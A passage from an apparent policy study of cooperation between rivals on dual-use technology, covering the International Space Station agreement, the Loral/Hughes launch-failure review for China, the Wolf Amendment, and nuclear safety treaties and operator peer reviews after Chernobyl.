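Under Article 9, the partner that provides a module decides whether a proposed use of it is peaceful. Japan can therefore refuse an American military experiment in its own laboratory, but it cannot stop the same experiment in an American one or use the rule to deny another partner electricity or other shared services. Spradling gave the example of an American military command post. Under the 1988 rules, which were much the same on this point, Europe could have complained or left, but it could not have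 forbidden the post. The station has no inspectorate, and partners need not accept arbitration.

Each owner thus polices the line between civil and military use in its own modules. This arrangement is much weaker than the safeguards on nuclear plants. It has worked partly because the station is a poor place for military secrets. People of several nationalities live on it, its orbit is well known, and its vibrations make precise observation difficult. The Pentagon has put technology experiments there but has kept its important space systems on its own satellites.

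Under Article 19, the partners normally exchange without restriction the data they need to connect modules, run them together and keep the crew safe. If that requires detailed design or manufacturing data, the supplier can mark the documents, and the recipient may then use them only for the station. The partners transfer classified material only if both sides agree. Each government can also refuse to transfer anything that its own export laws forbid, and the duty to protect marked data continues even if a country leaves. The rule follows the pattern of Apollo–Soyuz, where engineers shared details of the docking interface but withheld much about the systems behind it.

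The station's first module reached orbit in November 1998 and the first long-term crew in November 2000, but the agreement did not take effect until 27 March 2001, according to the US State Department's *Space Station* (1998). It did not take effect for Europe until 2007. Until then the Europeans relied mostly on a one-page promise to apply it as far as their own laws allowed.

### Iran, Crimea and Ukraine

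The first serious test came in March 2000, when the US Congress, angry about Russian help to Iran, passed the Iran Nonproliferation Act with no votes against. The law barred NASA from making new station payments to Russia unless the president certified that Moscow was working to stop such help. Lawmakers were trying to use civil cooperation to change Russian behaviour in a military field.

Their leverage disappeared when the Shuttle *Columbia* broke up in February 2003. NASA grounded the other Shuttles for more than two years, leaving only Russian Soyuz craft to carry crews. Russia owed NASA some flights under earlier deals, but these were due to run out in 2006. In 2005 Congress exempted the station from the ban, and later extended the exemption several times. NASA bought Soyuz seats, whose price rose from about $20 million to about $90 million each. Between the last Shuttle flight in 2011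 and the first crewed SpaceX flight in 2020, Americans had no other way to reach the station.

Russia was therefore in a strong position when it annexed Crimea in March 2014. In April NASA told its staff to suspend most contact with the Russian government but exempted the station. Dmitry Rogozin, the Russian deputy prime minister responsible for space, who was under American sanctions, suggested that the United States send its astronauts up by trampoline. In May he said Russia would not operate the station after 2020, and he threatened to stop selling rocket engines for American military launches. Russia kept supplying the engines, and in 2015 its space agency backed operating the station until 2024.

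The next shock came on 15 November 2021, when Russia destroyed one of its own old satellites with an anti-satellite missile, a kind of weapon that the earlier talks had failed to ban. The test created more than 1,500 pieces of trackable debris, and the station's crew, including two cosmonauts, had to shelter in their return craft. Cooperation on the station gave Washington no way to prevent the test.

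Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine followed three months later. When President Biden said that sanctions would damage Russia's space programme, Rogozin, by then head of the Russian space agency Roscosmos, asked who would stop the station from falling on America or Europe. He also halted engine sales to the United States. Yet on 30 March an American astronaut returned to Earth in a Soyuz with two cosmonauts, as planned. In July, after cosmonauts posed on board with the flags of Russian-backed separatists in eastern Ukraine, NASA publicly rebuked Russia, calling the display inconsistent with the station's peaceful purposes. NASA could do little more because the agreement provides no penalty.

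In July 2022 NASA and Roscosmos agreed to swap seats without payment. An American flew on a Soyuz that September, and a Russian flew with SpaceX in October. The swap is meant to ensure that if one country's spacecraft are grounded, each side will still have at least one person on board to run its equipment. When a Soyuz lost its coolant in December 2022, NASA made room in a SpaceX craft for the American who had arrived on the Soyuz, in case the crew had to escape. Russia later sent up an empty Soyuz to bring him and his two Russian crewmates home.

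The swap was useful again in January 2026, when NASA brought four people home early because one had a medical problem. The only American among the three left on board had come on a Soyuz. Without the swap, there would have been no Americans on the station until the next crew arrived in February.

### Who needs whom

Seat swaps insure against accidents, while the station's design makes a sudden break difficult in any case.

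| What the station needs | Main supplier | Substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping its height | Russian engines and cargo ships | American cargo ships have provided some boosts since 2018 |
| Holding its orientation | American gyroscopes, with Russian thrusters to help | Limited |
| Electricity | American solar panels, which also feed the Russian side | Smaller Russian panels |
| Carrying crews | Russia alone, 2011–20 | Both countries since 2020 |

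The physics behind Rogozin's threat is simple. Thin air at the station's altitude of about 420 km slows it down, so it sinks by roughly 2 km a month. Raising a circular orbit by a small height Δ*h* takes a change in speed of about

Δ*v* = (*v* / 2*r*) × Δ*h*,

where *v* is the orbital speed, 7,660 metres per second, and *r* is the distance from the centre of the Earth, 6,790 km. That comes to about 0.56 metres per second for each kilometre, or 14 metres per second a year. For a station of 420 tonnes and engines whose exhaust leaves at 2,900 metres per second, the job takes about two tonnes of propellant a year. A few cargo ships can carry that. Dodging debris and steering add to the total, and drag rises sharply when the Sun is active. Without any boosts, the station would probably fall within a year or two.

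In 2022 the United States could not have replaced Russia's engines quickly, but it could reasonably hope to do so within a few years. Russia could not easily detach its modules and run them alone, because they are old and rely partly on American electrical power. Either side could therefore wreck the station, but neither could take it from the other in working order. Article 28 requires a year's notice to withdraw. Rogozin's successor, Yury Borisov, announced in July 2022 that Russia would leave after 2024, but Russia did not follow this with formal notice, and in 2023 it committed to staying until 2028.

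The partners have not always trusted each other on technical matters. A tunnel at the end of a Russian module has leaked air since 2019, and by 2024 American and Russian engineers disagreed about both the cause and the danger. Article 19 requires partners to exchange safety data, but they can still draw different conclusions from it. Cooperation has also raised worries about the spillover of sensitive technology. In December 2025 Roscosmos removed a cosmonaut from a SpaceX flight about two months before launch. The investigative outlet The Insider reported that he had photographed confidential company material, while Roscosmos said only that he had moved to another job.

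### The end date

The United States, Europe, Japan and Canada plan to use the International Space Station until 2030, but Russia has committed only until 2028. The heads of NASA and Roscosmos met in Florida in July 2025, their first in-person meeting since 2018, and discussed operating the station until 2028 and then bringing it down together. In November 2025 a launch damaged the only pad from which Russia could send crews to the station, interrupting Russian flights for months. In March 2026 a US Senate committee backed extending American use to 2032, partly because the private stations meant to replace the station were behind schedule.

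The partners originally expected Russian cargo ships to push the station into the atmosphere at the end of its life. In 2024 NASA instead hired SpaceX to build a vehicle for the job for up to $843 million, aiming to drop the remains into a remote part of the ocean in early 2031. NASA therefore needs less Russian help, although Russian thrusters would still be useful for steering during the descent.

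### Better relations, or only a lasting exception?

Kızılaslan (2023), in *The US-Russia International Space Station (ISS) Cooperation*, argues that the partnership challenges offensive realism, the theory that great powers constantly seek more power at each other's expense. The partnership does show that rivals can depend on each other for their astronauts' lives through several political crises. A realist could answer that the station threatens nobody and has little military value, and that a self-interested state would stay because leaving would hurt it.

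The case that cooperation improved relations is strongest for the 1990s, when joint work gave Russian engineers income and brought Russia closer to Western export rules. Relations later worsened while the station kept running, and cooperation in orbit did not prevent Russia's seizure of Crimea, its 2021 anti-satellite test or its invasion of Ukraine. It did keep a working channel open between the space agencies when most others had closed. The crews and controllers clearly learned to rely on each other, but there is no sign that their trust spread to the people who decide about war.

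The station also has not led to a joint successor. Russia declined a minor role in the American-led plan for a station near the Moon, and in 2021 it agreed to plan a lunar base with China, which American law largely bars from cooperating with NASA. This suggests that the two countries had not learned to prefer working together. They have kept sharing the old station largely because they had already built it as one machine.

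## Help after a failed launch: the United States and China in space

American distrust of working with China in space goes back largely to the failed launch of Intelsat 708, a communications satellite built by the American firm Loral. At about 3 a.m. on 15 February 1996, a new Chinese rocket, the Long March 3B, took off with the satellite from Xichang in south-western China. The rocket tipped over before it cleared the launch tower, flew roughly parallel to the ground and hit a hillside after 22 seconds. The explosion destroyed a nearby village. FlightGlobal reported an early official count of four dead and 52 injured. Chinese officials later put the deaths at six, and other estimates were as high as about 100.

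China had been launching American-built satellites since 1990 under a civil–military split that the Reagan administration had approved in 1988. American satellite makers got cheap launches, and China signed an agreement to protect their technology. The companies could tell Chinese engineers what they needed to know to attach a satellite to a rocket but could not help them improve the rocket. Export licences set these limits, and Pentagon monitors were supposed to watch the launches and the technical meetings.

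### The insurers' review

Insurers had by then paid out nearly $500 million over failed Chinese launches. Within two weeks of the crash, Chinese engineers had traced it to the rocket's guidance unit. But at a meeting in Beijing on 14 March, the insurers of the next satellite, Apstar 1A, refused to cover its launch without a full report on the cause and an independent review of it.

In April the state launch company, China Great Wall Industry, asked a Loral vice-president, Wah Lim, to chair the review. Lim recruited engineers from Loral, two from Hughes, the American company that had built Apstar 1A, and several European and retired experts. They met Chinese engineers in California in late April and in Beijing a week later. Loral had no licence for this work, and no government monitor attended.

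The Chinese team blamed a broken wire in one part of the guidance unit. The reviewers replied that this did not explain all the data the rocket had radioed back before it crashed. They named two other possible locations for the fault and recommended testing all three. Chinese engineers did so, and within weeks they found the fault in one of the two places the reviewers had named.

On 11 April an outside member of Loral's security committee advised that the State Department should see any report before the Chinese did. The other members agreed, but nobody took on the job of asking the department. On 10 May a Loral engineer faxed the report to Beijing. A Pentagon export analyst found out a few days later from an article in a trade newspaper, and the State Department told both companies to stop.

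### Why advice on failures is dual-use

A satellite launch rocket and a long-range missile do much the same job for the first few minutes of flight. According to the Congressional Research Service's *China* (2003), the CIA compared the two in 11 categories of technology. Six were the same, four were similar, and only the warhead was unique to missiles. China's DF-5A missile also served as the booster for its Long March 2, 3 and 4 rockets.

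To review a failure, engineers list every fault that could explain the flight data and test each one on the ground until they can reproduce what happened. The method works equally well for a missile that fails in a test. Reliability also has direct military value. China then had about 20 missiles that could reach most of the United States. According to FlightGlobal, Chinese commercial launches had lost three satellites in nine attempts. If the missiles had roughly the same two-thirds success rate, about 13 would arrive. If nine in ten worked, 18 would arrive, and China would need 27 missiles at the lower rate to match that. The missiles' real reliability was secret, so these figures only illustrate the effect.

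The reviewers' report also criticised ground safety around the launch site. Advice on keeping people out of a rocket's path protects villagers without helping anyone build missiles. Explaining why rockets fail also protects villagers, but it helps missile engineers too, just as some AI safety research also makes AI systems more capable.

American export law covers this kind of help even when all the facts are public. Anyone can give a foreigner an encyclopaedia article without a licence, but an experienced engineer who uses the article to guide a technical discussion may need one, because the engineer also conveys which facts matter.

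### The Cox committee and its critics

In April 1998 the *New York Times* reported that the Justice Department was investigating Loral and Hughes. That June the House set up a committee under Christopher Cox, a California Republican, and in October it widened the inquiry to possible spying at American nuclear weapons laboratories. The committee's bipartisan report, *U.S. National Security and Military/Commercial Concerns with the People’s Republic of China* (1999), partly declassified that May, concluded that the two companies had given China missile-related know-how without the required licences. It noted that by 1997 Chinese engineers were making 44 corrections to the Long March 3B, which covered every recommendation in the review.

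Government agencies had already disagreed about how much harm the review did.

| Who judged the Intelsat review | When | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | June 1996 | No significant missile know-how had passed to China |
| Defense Department | August 1996 | Potential for moderate harm to national security |
| State Department | March 1997 | The advice could significantly improve the reliability of the rocket's guidance system |
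| Pentagon's technology security office | May 1997 | A serious violation, likely to make Chinese rockets and missiles more reliable |
| Team from several agencies | July 1998 | China may have found the fault sooner, and its exposure to Western diagnostic methods was the greatest concern |

The 1998 team also thought China was unlikely to use this guidance unit in a future long-range missile, but the Cox committee's technical expert thought engineers could adapt it for that purpose.

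Loral answered that the fault was a "low-tech" bad solder joint, which the Chinese had found by themselves. Admiral Joseph Prueher, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, said that help connected with satellite launches had improved Chinese missiles "only incrementally". John Pike of the Federation of American Scientists pointed out that the satellite rockets were longer than the missiles, bent more in flight and had bigger nose cones, so some of their problems were specific to the rockets. *The Cox Committee Report*, a critique by Stanford University scholars published later in 1999, found the committee's language inflammatory and some of its claims poorly supported.

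Given the order of events, the review probably helped find the fault. But finding one bad joint a few months sooner was a modest military gain, and nobody has publicly shown that it improved a Chinese missile. The diagnostic method was a more serious worry, but nobody could measure its effect. According to the Congressional Research Service, China reported 28 successful launches in a row from October 1996, but Chinese engineers might have managed that without the reviewers.

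No court ruled on these arguments. In January 2002 Loral settled with the State Department for $20 million without admitting or denying the charges. The settlement included a $14 million fine and at least $6 million for better export controls. The Justice Department dropped its criminal investigations of both companies. The State Department then charged Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, with 123 violations. They settled for $32 million in March 2003 and acknowledged that help after a failed launch could aid missile development.

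Those charges also covered a review Hughes made after a Chinese rocket destroyed its Apstar-2 satellite in January 1995. A single licensing officer at the Commerce Department had cleared the review for release without consulting the Pentagon or the State Department. The Pentagon later concluded that Hughes had helped Chinese engineers correct serious flaws in how they calculated the forces on a rocket in flight. Lockheed Martin likewise had a Commerce Department licence for its assessment of a Chinese satellite motor, and in 2000 it settled charges over that work for $13 million. In both cases, one part of the government had approved work that another part judged unlawful.

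### Satellites on the munitions list

President Clinton moved the licensing of commercial satellites from the State Department to the Commerce Department in 1996. Congress reversed this in 1998, and in March 1999 communications satellites returned to the munitions list, which also covers tanks and missiles. Sanctions over Chinese missile exports blocked new satellite sales to China from September 2001.

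The rules also covered components, so the maker of a European satellite containing a listed American part needed American permission to send it to a Chinese launch site. One European manufacturer responded by designing satellites without such parts, so foreign customers could still use the Long March 3B even though the rules kept American engineers away from it. China launched one of these satellites, Chinasat-6B, on that rocket in 2007.

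The Aerospace Industries Association, an American trade body, estimated in 2012 that the controls had cost American satellite makers $21 billion in sales between 1999 and 2009. The estimate came from the companies that wanted the rules relaxed, and it is hard to separate the effect of the rules from the collapse in telecommunications investment after 2000 and from stronger European competition. The Pentagon and the State Department nevertheless told Congress in 2012 that the government could take most communications satellites off the munitions list without harming national security. The Obama administration did so in 2014, but Congress kept the ban on sending them to China.

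The controls prevented a repeat of the 1996 review because American satellites no longer flew on Chinese rockets, leaving American engineers no failed launches to investigate. But the controls came too late to keep the lessons of that review from China, and they ended American companies' inside view of the Chinese launch industry.

### The Wolf Amendment

Export controls restrict what companies may send abroad, and in 2011 Congress also restricted NASA. Frank Wolf, a Virginia Republican who chaired the House subcommittee that funds the agency, added a clause to a spending law. According to Payload's *A Debate on the Wolf Amendment*, the clause bars NASA and the White House science office from spending money on a "bilateral policy, program, order, or contract of any kind" with China. They also may not "participate, collaborate, or coordinate bilaterally in any way" with China or a Chinese-owned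 company, or pay to host official Chinese visitors at NASA sites. Wolf cited China's human rights record, its secrecy and its efforts to acquire foreign technology.

Wolf's clause restricts cooperation according to who the partner is, whereas the other splits described so far depend on the activity, material or knowledge involved. The ban therefore covers joint work on the chemistry of Moon rocks as well as joint work on engines. Because the clause is part of a yearly spending law, Congress has to keep renewing it, and majorities of both parties have done so.

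The word "bilateral" leaves room for meetings and projects that involve other countries. In 2013 NASA managers barred Chinese scientists from an astronomy conference in California, and some American astronomers announced a boycott. Wolf wrote to NASA that the law did not cover such meetings, and the agency let the Chinese scientists apply.

Later versions of the clause allow bilateral work if NASA certifies to Congress in advance that the activity poses no risk of passing on sensitive technology or data, and if the FBI agrees. According to the House Select Committee on China's *Research Security for America's Future in Space* (2026), NASA reported fewer than 50 such certifications in all, covering conferences and meetings as well as research.

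Some bilateral contacts have concerned safety. In early 2021 NASA and China's space agency exchanged data on the orbits of their Mars spacecraft to avoid a collision. In October 2025 a NASA official said that the Chinese agency had warned of a possible collision between the two countries' satellites and had offered to move its own. NASA had been sending such warnings to China for years, but this was the first it had received from China.

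The best-known clearance concerned lunar samples. In December 2020 the Chinese robotic mission Chang'e-5 brought back about 1.7 kg of rock and soil. The lava was about two billion years old, roughly a billion years younger than any collected by Apollo astronauts, so it could show how long volcanoes stayed active on the Moon. In late 2023 NASA certified to Congress that researchers it funded could apply to study the samples. In April 2025 China chose seven institutions from six countries, including Brown University and Stony Brook University in the United States. The clearance applied only to Chang'e-5, so NASA-funded work on the far-side samples that Chang'e-6 brought back in 2024 would need a separate one. Chinese officials complained that their scientists had no similar access to the Apollo samples.

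### Has the ban worked?

*Research Security for America's Future in Space* argues that NASA and the universities have enforced the ban poorly. The committee's staff found more than 2,000 papers over ten years that linked NASA support or data with Chinese institutions, and judged that hundreds of them might break the law, including some written with universities that work for the Chinese military. In December 2024 the University of Delaware settled a civil case over its failure to disclose that a researcher on a NASA grant had ties to the Chinese government, including a post at a Chinese university. The committee says the researcher had been the scientific lead on a Chinese radar satellite.

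A joint paper is evidence that scientists worked together, but not that anything of military value reached China. Some of the papers used only data that NASA makes public. The findings do show that a ban on an entire partner is hard to police, because NASA relied on universities to declare their own Chinese connections. The committee credited NASA with recently setting up an office to check.

In the debate that Payload reported, Dean Cheng of the Potomac Institute for Policy Studies defended the ban, arguing that the Chinese military is involved even in civil space projects and in work at leading universities. He also thought the Chinese less open than the Soviets had been, which would make Apollo–Soyuz a poor guide. Dan Hart of the Atlantic Council replied that export controls already protect sensitive technology, and that the ban rules out small projects that might gradually build up contact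 between the two countries. Hart's case is strongest for science such as the study of lunar samples, where there is little to steal. Joint engineering is where Cheng's concerns carry the most weight, because Chinese companies that build rockets also build missiles, and engineers learn from each other in ways that are hard to cover in an export licence.

China meanwhile built its own space station, Tiangong, and finished its three main modules in 2022. The plan dates from 1992, when China approved a crewed programme leading to a station, and the United States had kept China out of the International Space Station well before Wolf's clause in the 2011 law. Space Daily's *China was effectively shut out of the International Space Station* (2026) links Tiangong to that law, which closed off an alternative to a Chinese station but came after China had planned one. If the International Space Station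 comes down around 2030 before a commercial replacement is ready, Tiangong could be the only permanently crewed outpost in Earth orbit.

In 2019 China became the first country to land a probe on the far side of the Moon, and it plans to land people on the Moon by 2030. Exclusion by NASA did not isolate China, whose Chang'e-6 mission carried French, Italian and Swedish instruments. The United States also has less influence over China's crewed programme than over Russia's, because the American and Chinese programmes share no equipment that either country would lose in a dispute.

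### Beyond NASA

In 2026 the United States moved towards similar limits on much more of its science. Quaggin (2026) reports in *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions* that in July the foundation, which funds much of the country's basic research, replaced case-by-case approval with a full ban on work with Chinese institutions on government watch lists. In October the House Select Committee on China, in *How to Stop China's Theft of Taxpayer-Funded Research* (2026), pressed Congress to pass the Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act, which would tighten the rules further.

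The White House budget office has proposed the broadest change, a rule that would in effect extend the Wolf Amendment to all federally funded research without a vote in Congress. Global Times' *Proposed US rule barring China science collaboration sparks outcry from US scientists* (2026), a Chinese state newspaper's summary of reporting by the *Washington Post*, describes nearly half a million public comments. The *Post* analysed 50,000 of them and found about 88% negative, but not all the objections were about China, because the rule would also give political appointees more say over grants. Tobin Smith of the Association of American Universities argued that the rule's supporters still imagine the United States has a Soviet-era lead in science, which it no longer has over China. The rule was due to take effect in October, but a temporary spending law delayed it until December. It was still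 a proposal on 7 December, when McLean's *Proposed OMB rule would upend scientific research, experts say* (2026) reported warnings that it would weaken peer review.

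## Nuclear safety after Chernobyl: a treaty for civil plants only

Most of the cooperation described so far gave each side something it wanted, such as weather data, reactor fuel or seats on a spacecraft. Rival governments began working together on reactor safety mainly because an accident in one country could contaminate the others. The 1986 Chernobyl accident made this obvious, partly because the Soviet government tried to hide it.

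### Sixty-eight hours

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded at 1:23 a.m. on Saturday 26 April 1986. The Soviet government warned no other country. On Monday morning a worker's contaminated shoes set off a radiation alarm at Sweden's Forsmark nuclear plant, about 1,100 km away. Managers sent about 600 people home and searched the plant's reactors for a leak. Swedish scientists then worked out from the winds and the mix of radioactive materials that the source was a damaged reactor in the Soviet Union. Soviet officials at first denied knowing of any accident. The news agency TASS announced one in a few sentences at 9 p.m. that day, nearly 68 hours after the explosion.

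The delay mattered most for iodine-131, a radioactive form of iodine that collects in the thyroid gland. Children take it in mainly through milk from cows that have grazed on contaminated grass. Tablets of ordinary iodine fill the thyroid and keep the radioactive form out, but they work well only if taken shortly before exposure or within a few hours after it. Governments can also keep fresh milk off the market. Iodine-131 has a half-life of eight days, so only about 7% is left after a month. Governments can use these cheap measures only if they know about the accident.

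Poland began handing out iodine on the evening of 29 April and reached more than 10 million children within days. The radioactive cloud had arrived about two days earlier, so many of the doses came late. Soviet secrecy did more harm inside the Soviet Union, where many children in Ukraine and Belarus kept drinking contaminated milk. By 2005 doctors had found more than 6,000 cases of thyroid cancer among people exposed as children in Ukraine, Belarus and the affected parts of Russia.

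Much of the damage abroad would have happened even with a prompt warning. Some British hill farmers faced restrictions on selling their sheep until 2012 because rain washed radioactive caesium into the soil in early May 1986, after the accident had become public.

### The conventions of 1986

On 14 May Mikhail Gorbachev proposed an international system of prompt warning. That August, Soviet scientists gave foreign experts in Vienna an unusually frank account of the accident, and on 26 September, five months after the explosion, members of the IAEA adopted two conventions. They could move quickly because the agency had already published voluntary guidelines on both subjects, though governments had shown little interest in turning them into law. The *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) took effect a month later, thirty days after three states had accepted it.

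Under Article 1 of the notification convention, a state must give notice if an accident at a listed facility or activity releases radioactive material, or probably will, and the release could cross a border in amounts that matter for another country's safety. The list covers:

- any nuclear reactor "wherever located";
- any plant in the nuclear fuel cycle and any radioactive waste facility;
- the transport and storage of nuclear fuel and waste;
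- radioactive materials used in farming, industry, medicine and research, or to power spacecraft.

The government must tell the countries at risk and the IAEA "forthwith" what happened, when and where. It must then share what it knows about the cause, the size of the release and the weather that will carry it. Each country keeps a contact point open at all hours. People who propose alerts for AI incidents often cite this arrangement.

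The list covers both civil and military facilities. "Wherever located" includes reactors on submarines and warships, as well as those that make plutonium for bombs. The list leaves out nuclear weapons and nuclear tests. Under Article 3, states "may" give notice of other accidents, and all five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the NPT have said they would do so voluntarily. A state therefore has a legal duty to report a naval reactor accident that contaminates a neighbour's coast, but not the accidental dropping of a bomb that scatters plutonium.

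The convention does not specify how large a release must be before it has to be reported, and the government responsible for the accident makes that judgment. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive isotope found in spent fuel. A large group of scientists concluded in 2019 that it had probably come from Mayak, a reprocessing complex in the southern Urals. Russia denied this. The convention covers plants like Mayak, but the amounts outside Russia were too small to harm anyone, so Russia could have argued that it did not have to report the release.

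In August 2019 an explosion at a Russian military test site on the White Sea killed five nuclear specialists and briefly raised radiation in a nearby city to as much as 16 times the normal level. American officials said the cause was a nuclear-powered missile. Over the following days, several Russian monitoring stations stopped sending data abroad. It was again unclear whether the accident was serious enough to require reporting, and this time the information being kept secret was military.

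A government that keeps quiet about a large nuclear accident is still likely to be found out, as Moscow was when contamination on a worker's shoes set off a radiation alarm in Sweden. It therefore gives up little by promising to report such accidents. The convention gives other countries earlier warning, and it needs no inspectors because those countries' own instruments can detect an accident that goes unreported.

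The second convention lets a state ask any other member or the IAEA for assistance, whether or not the accident happened on its own soil, according to the IAEA's text. The state must say what kind of help it needs, and the others decide what they can offer. This convention has no list of facilities, so it does not rule out a request after a military accident. It was first used in 1987 in the Brazilian city of Goiânia, where scavengers had broken open an abandoned radiotherapy machine and four people died of radiation exposure.

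### A treaty for power stations

The 1986 conventions deal with accidents that have already begun. Governments adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety in June 1994 to prevent accidents. Their main concern was the Soviet-designed reactors still running in Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union. GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2010) explains that the negotiators relied on incentives and general principles so that countries with unsafe reactors would be willing to join. Members promise, among other things, to maintain an independent regulator, assess each plant's safety throughout its life and test emergency plans. The treaty provides no penalty for breaking these promises.

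The treaty's definitions limit it to civil plants. According to the IAEA's *Introduction to the CNS and Its Associated Rules of Procedure and Guidelines* (2024), it applies to "any land-based civil nuclear power plant" and to facilities on the same site that are directly related to running it. It leaves out submarine reactors, research reactors such as India's CIRUS, separate enrichment and reprocessing plants, and everything in the weapons complex. A navy that fully explained why its submarine reactors were safe would reveal a good deal about their power and how long they could run without refuelling. A 1997 companion treaty on spent fuel and waste covers military material only if its owner chooses to declare it or transfers it permanently to civil control.

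The treaty covers reactors according to their purpose, which has little to do with how dangerous they are. The Chernobyl design descended from Soviet reactors that made plutonium for bombs. Russia kept three of those reactors running until 2008–10 because they also heated nearby towns. They had no modern containment building, yet the treaty did not oblige Russia to report on them. The treaty's definition is also limited to "land-based" plants, which excludes the floating nuclear power station Russia has run in the Arctic since 2020. In April 2026 the members agreed to consider how to discuss which types of reactor the definition should cover.

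| Agreement | What it covers | Main omission | What members must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification, 1986 | All reactors, including military ones, the fuel cycle, and many uses of radioactive materials | Nuclear weapons and tests | Report a release that could matter across a border |
| Assistance, 1986 | Any nuclear accident or radiological emergency | None by type of facility | Respond to requests, but decide for themselves whether to help |
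| Nuclear Safety, 1994 | Land-based civil power plants | All military reactors, research reactors, most fuel plants | Report on safety and answer other members' questions |

Members review each other's work every three years, without visiting any plants. Each government files a national report at least seven and a half months before the review meeting. Other governments can post written questions until four months before the meeting, and answers are due one month before it. At the meeting in Vienna, members split into groups, where each country presents its report and takes further questions. The group then agrees by consensus on a written review, which may include "challenges" the country should work on. The debates are confidential, but the IAEA publishes the national reports afterwards unless a government objects.

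The IAEA's *Summary Report* (2026) on the latest meeting, in April 2026, shows how seriously governments take the treaty. Of its 98 members, 87 attended. Members had submitted 5,481 written questions, of which 5,246 were answered on time and only 79 got no answer. A third of members asked no questions, and 13 filed no report, but none of those 13 has a nuclear power plant. China filed its report late. India and Pakistan take part, although they have refused to join the NPT. Iran is not a member, so other governments cannot use this forum to ask about its Bushehr plant.

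The evidence that these reviews make reactors safer is thin. GAO surveyed 64 members in 2009 and 2010 and received 32 completed responses. Most respondents thought the convention useful, especially its demand for independent regulators and regular reports. Half said it was less useful because the reports contained no measures of performance. These were the opinions of officials who ran the process. Other pressures also explain the clearest improvement, the closure of the oldest Soviet-designed reactors. Lithuania, Slovakia and Bulgaria shut theirs to join the European Union, and Ukraine closed the last reactor at Chernobyl in 2000 after Western governments promised it money.

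Japan is the worst counterexample. Its regulator was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power, although Article 8 of the convention calls for an effective separation between regulation and promotion. Reviewers could ask about this arrangement but had no power to change it, and it survived four rounds of review before the Fukushima accident. After a tsunami caused three reactors there to melt down in March 2011, a Japanese parliamentary inquiry blamed collusion between the regulator and the industry.

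Some governments then tried to give the treaty more force. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2015), an American think tank, Russia and Switzerland proposed making the IAEA's safety standards and reviews compulsory, but China, India and the United States rejected this as an intrusion on their sovereignty. Switzerland later sought a narrower amendment with stricter design requirements. Bloomberg's *Swiss Abandon Nuclear-Safety Push Amid U.S.-Russian Opposition* reports that in February 2015 diplomats from 77 countries adopted a non-binding declaration instead. The United States and Russia both opposed the amendment, despite their open dispute over Crimea, because both had large fleets of old reactors that would have been expensive to upgrade.

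### Reviews among operators

The companies that run nuclear plants do visit each other's sites. In May 1989 they founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in Moscow. It has regional centres in Atlanta, Paris, Moscow and Tokyo and no direct link to any government. They modelled it on an institute that American utilities had set up after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. A retired admiral who had commanded the first nuclear submarine ran that institute in its early years, so some of the methods that Soviet and American plants came to share had roots in the US Navy.

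Alexey Kovynev, a former shift supervisor at Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia plant, described how WANO reviews a plant in Nuclear Engineering International in 2014. The plant sends the reviewers its procedures, event analyses and performance data about six months in advance. A leader with at least ten years in the industry then arrives with a team of up to 25 experienced operators from several countries. For at least ten working days they watch crews at work, interview staff and check records. Each reviewer has a counterpart at the plant, and the team compares notes every day. It records each gap between the plant's practice and the best practice elsewhere as an "area for improvement", with the facts and likely causes. Before leaving, the reviewers agree the facts with the plant's managers and present the main problems to the company's chief executive. A smaller team usually returns about two years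 later to see what has changed.

The report goes only to the company and WANO's regional centres. Kovynev says this is because operators talk more freely about mistakes if nobody will publish them. He also said that nobody enjoys having their work reviewed, and that reviewers try to behave as partners instead of inspectors. Since Fukushima, WANO has aimed to review every plant every four years. It also began giving each chief executive a confidential numerical score after a review, according to EPRI Journal (2017), an American electricity research magazine. According to World Nuclear News' *WANO rolls out new enhanced monitoring initiative*, WANO has done more than 1,000 reviews in 35 years and now collects about 60 performance indicators each quarter from more than 400 reactors.

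This is much closer scrutiny than governments accept under the 1994 treaty. Operators have a strong commercial reason to submit to it, because one bad accident can close plants around the world. Within months of Fukushima, Germany decided to shut all of its reactors. Secrecy makes people candid in the reviews, but it also prevents the public from checking how much the reviews help. The reviews are also mostly limited to how people run a plant, and Kovynev says that WANO does not advise on design. At Fukushima the tsunami was higher than the defences in the plant's design, and good operating habits could not have made up for that.

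### Safety help for a rival's weapons

Rivals can also cooperate on the safety of nuclear weapons, which the 1994 treaty left out. In an agreement of September 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union each promised to improve its safeguards against the accidental or unauthorised use of its nuclear weapons. Each also promised to tell the other at once about any unexplained incident involving a possible nuclear detonation that could create a risk of war. Under the later notification convention, reporting weapons accidents was voluntary. The 1971 agreement was meant to stop one side mistaking an accident for an attack, so a private message between the two governments was enough.

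American officials had also told Moscow about permissive action links, safety locks that prevent a nuclear weapon from going off unless someone enters the right code. The Kennedy administration ordered these locks for American weapons in Europe in June 1962, after members of Congress had found that allied forces could get at some of the weapons too easily. That December, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, John McNaughton, the Pentagon's top lawyer, described the locks in a public speech, partly so that Soviet officials would learn of them. When Chinese experts were interested in similar help in the 1990s, Washington withheld it.

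In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding attributes the difference to the technology rather than to how friendly the countries were. The United States was on better terms with China in the 1990s than with the Soviet Union in 1962, yet it was less generous to China. A government can describe a simple safety method in general terms, and the other side's engineers can build their own version. A complex method depends on know-how that is hard to write down, so experts from both countries have to work closely together and may expose sensitive details of their weapons. Governments will allow that only if the experts have had time to build trust.

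The history of the locks supports this explanation. In 1962 they were fairly simple devices, and most of the benefit came from knowing that they existed. By the 1990s American engineers were building them deep into the warhead, where a thief could not easily bypass them. Explaining why would have revealed part of how the warhead worked. American and Chinese weapons scientists had begun exchanges in the mid-1990s, but these ended in the uproar over spying that also produced the Cox committee's report.

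Washington may have had other reasons for not helping China. The Soviet Union had several thousand nuclear weapons in 1962, while China in the 1990s had a few hundred and was thought to store most of its warheads apart from its missiles. An unauthorised launch was therefore less likely, and Washington had less to gain by helping. Good locks might also have made Chinese commanders more comfortable with keeping warheads on their missiles, ready to fire. Ding's comparison also covers few countries, and the United States is always the supplier, so it is hard to separate the effect of the technology from other factors.

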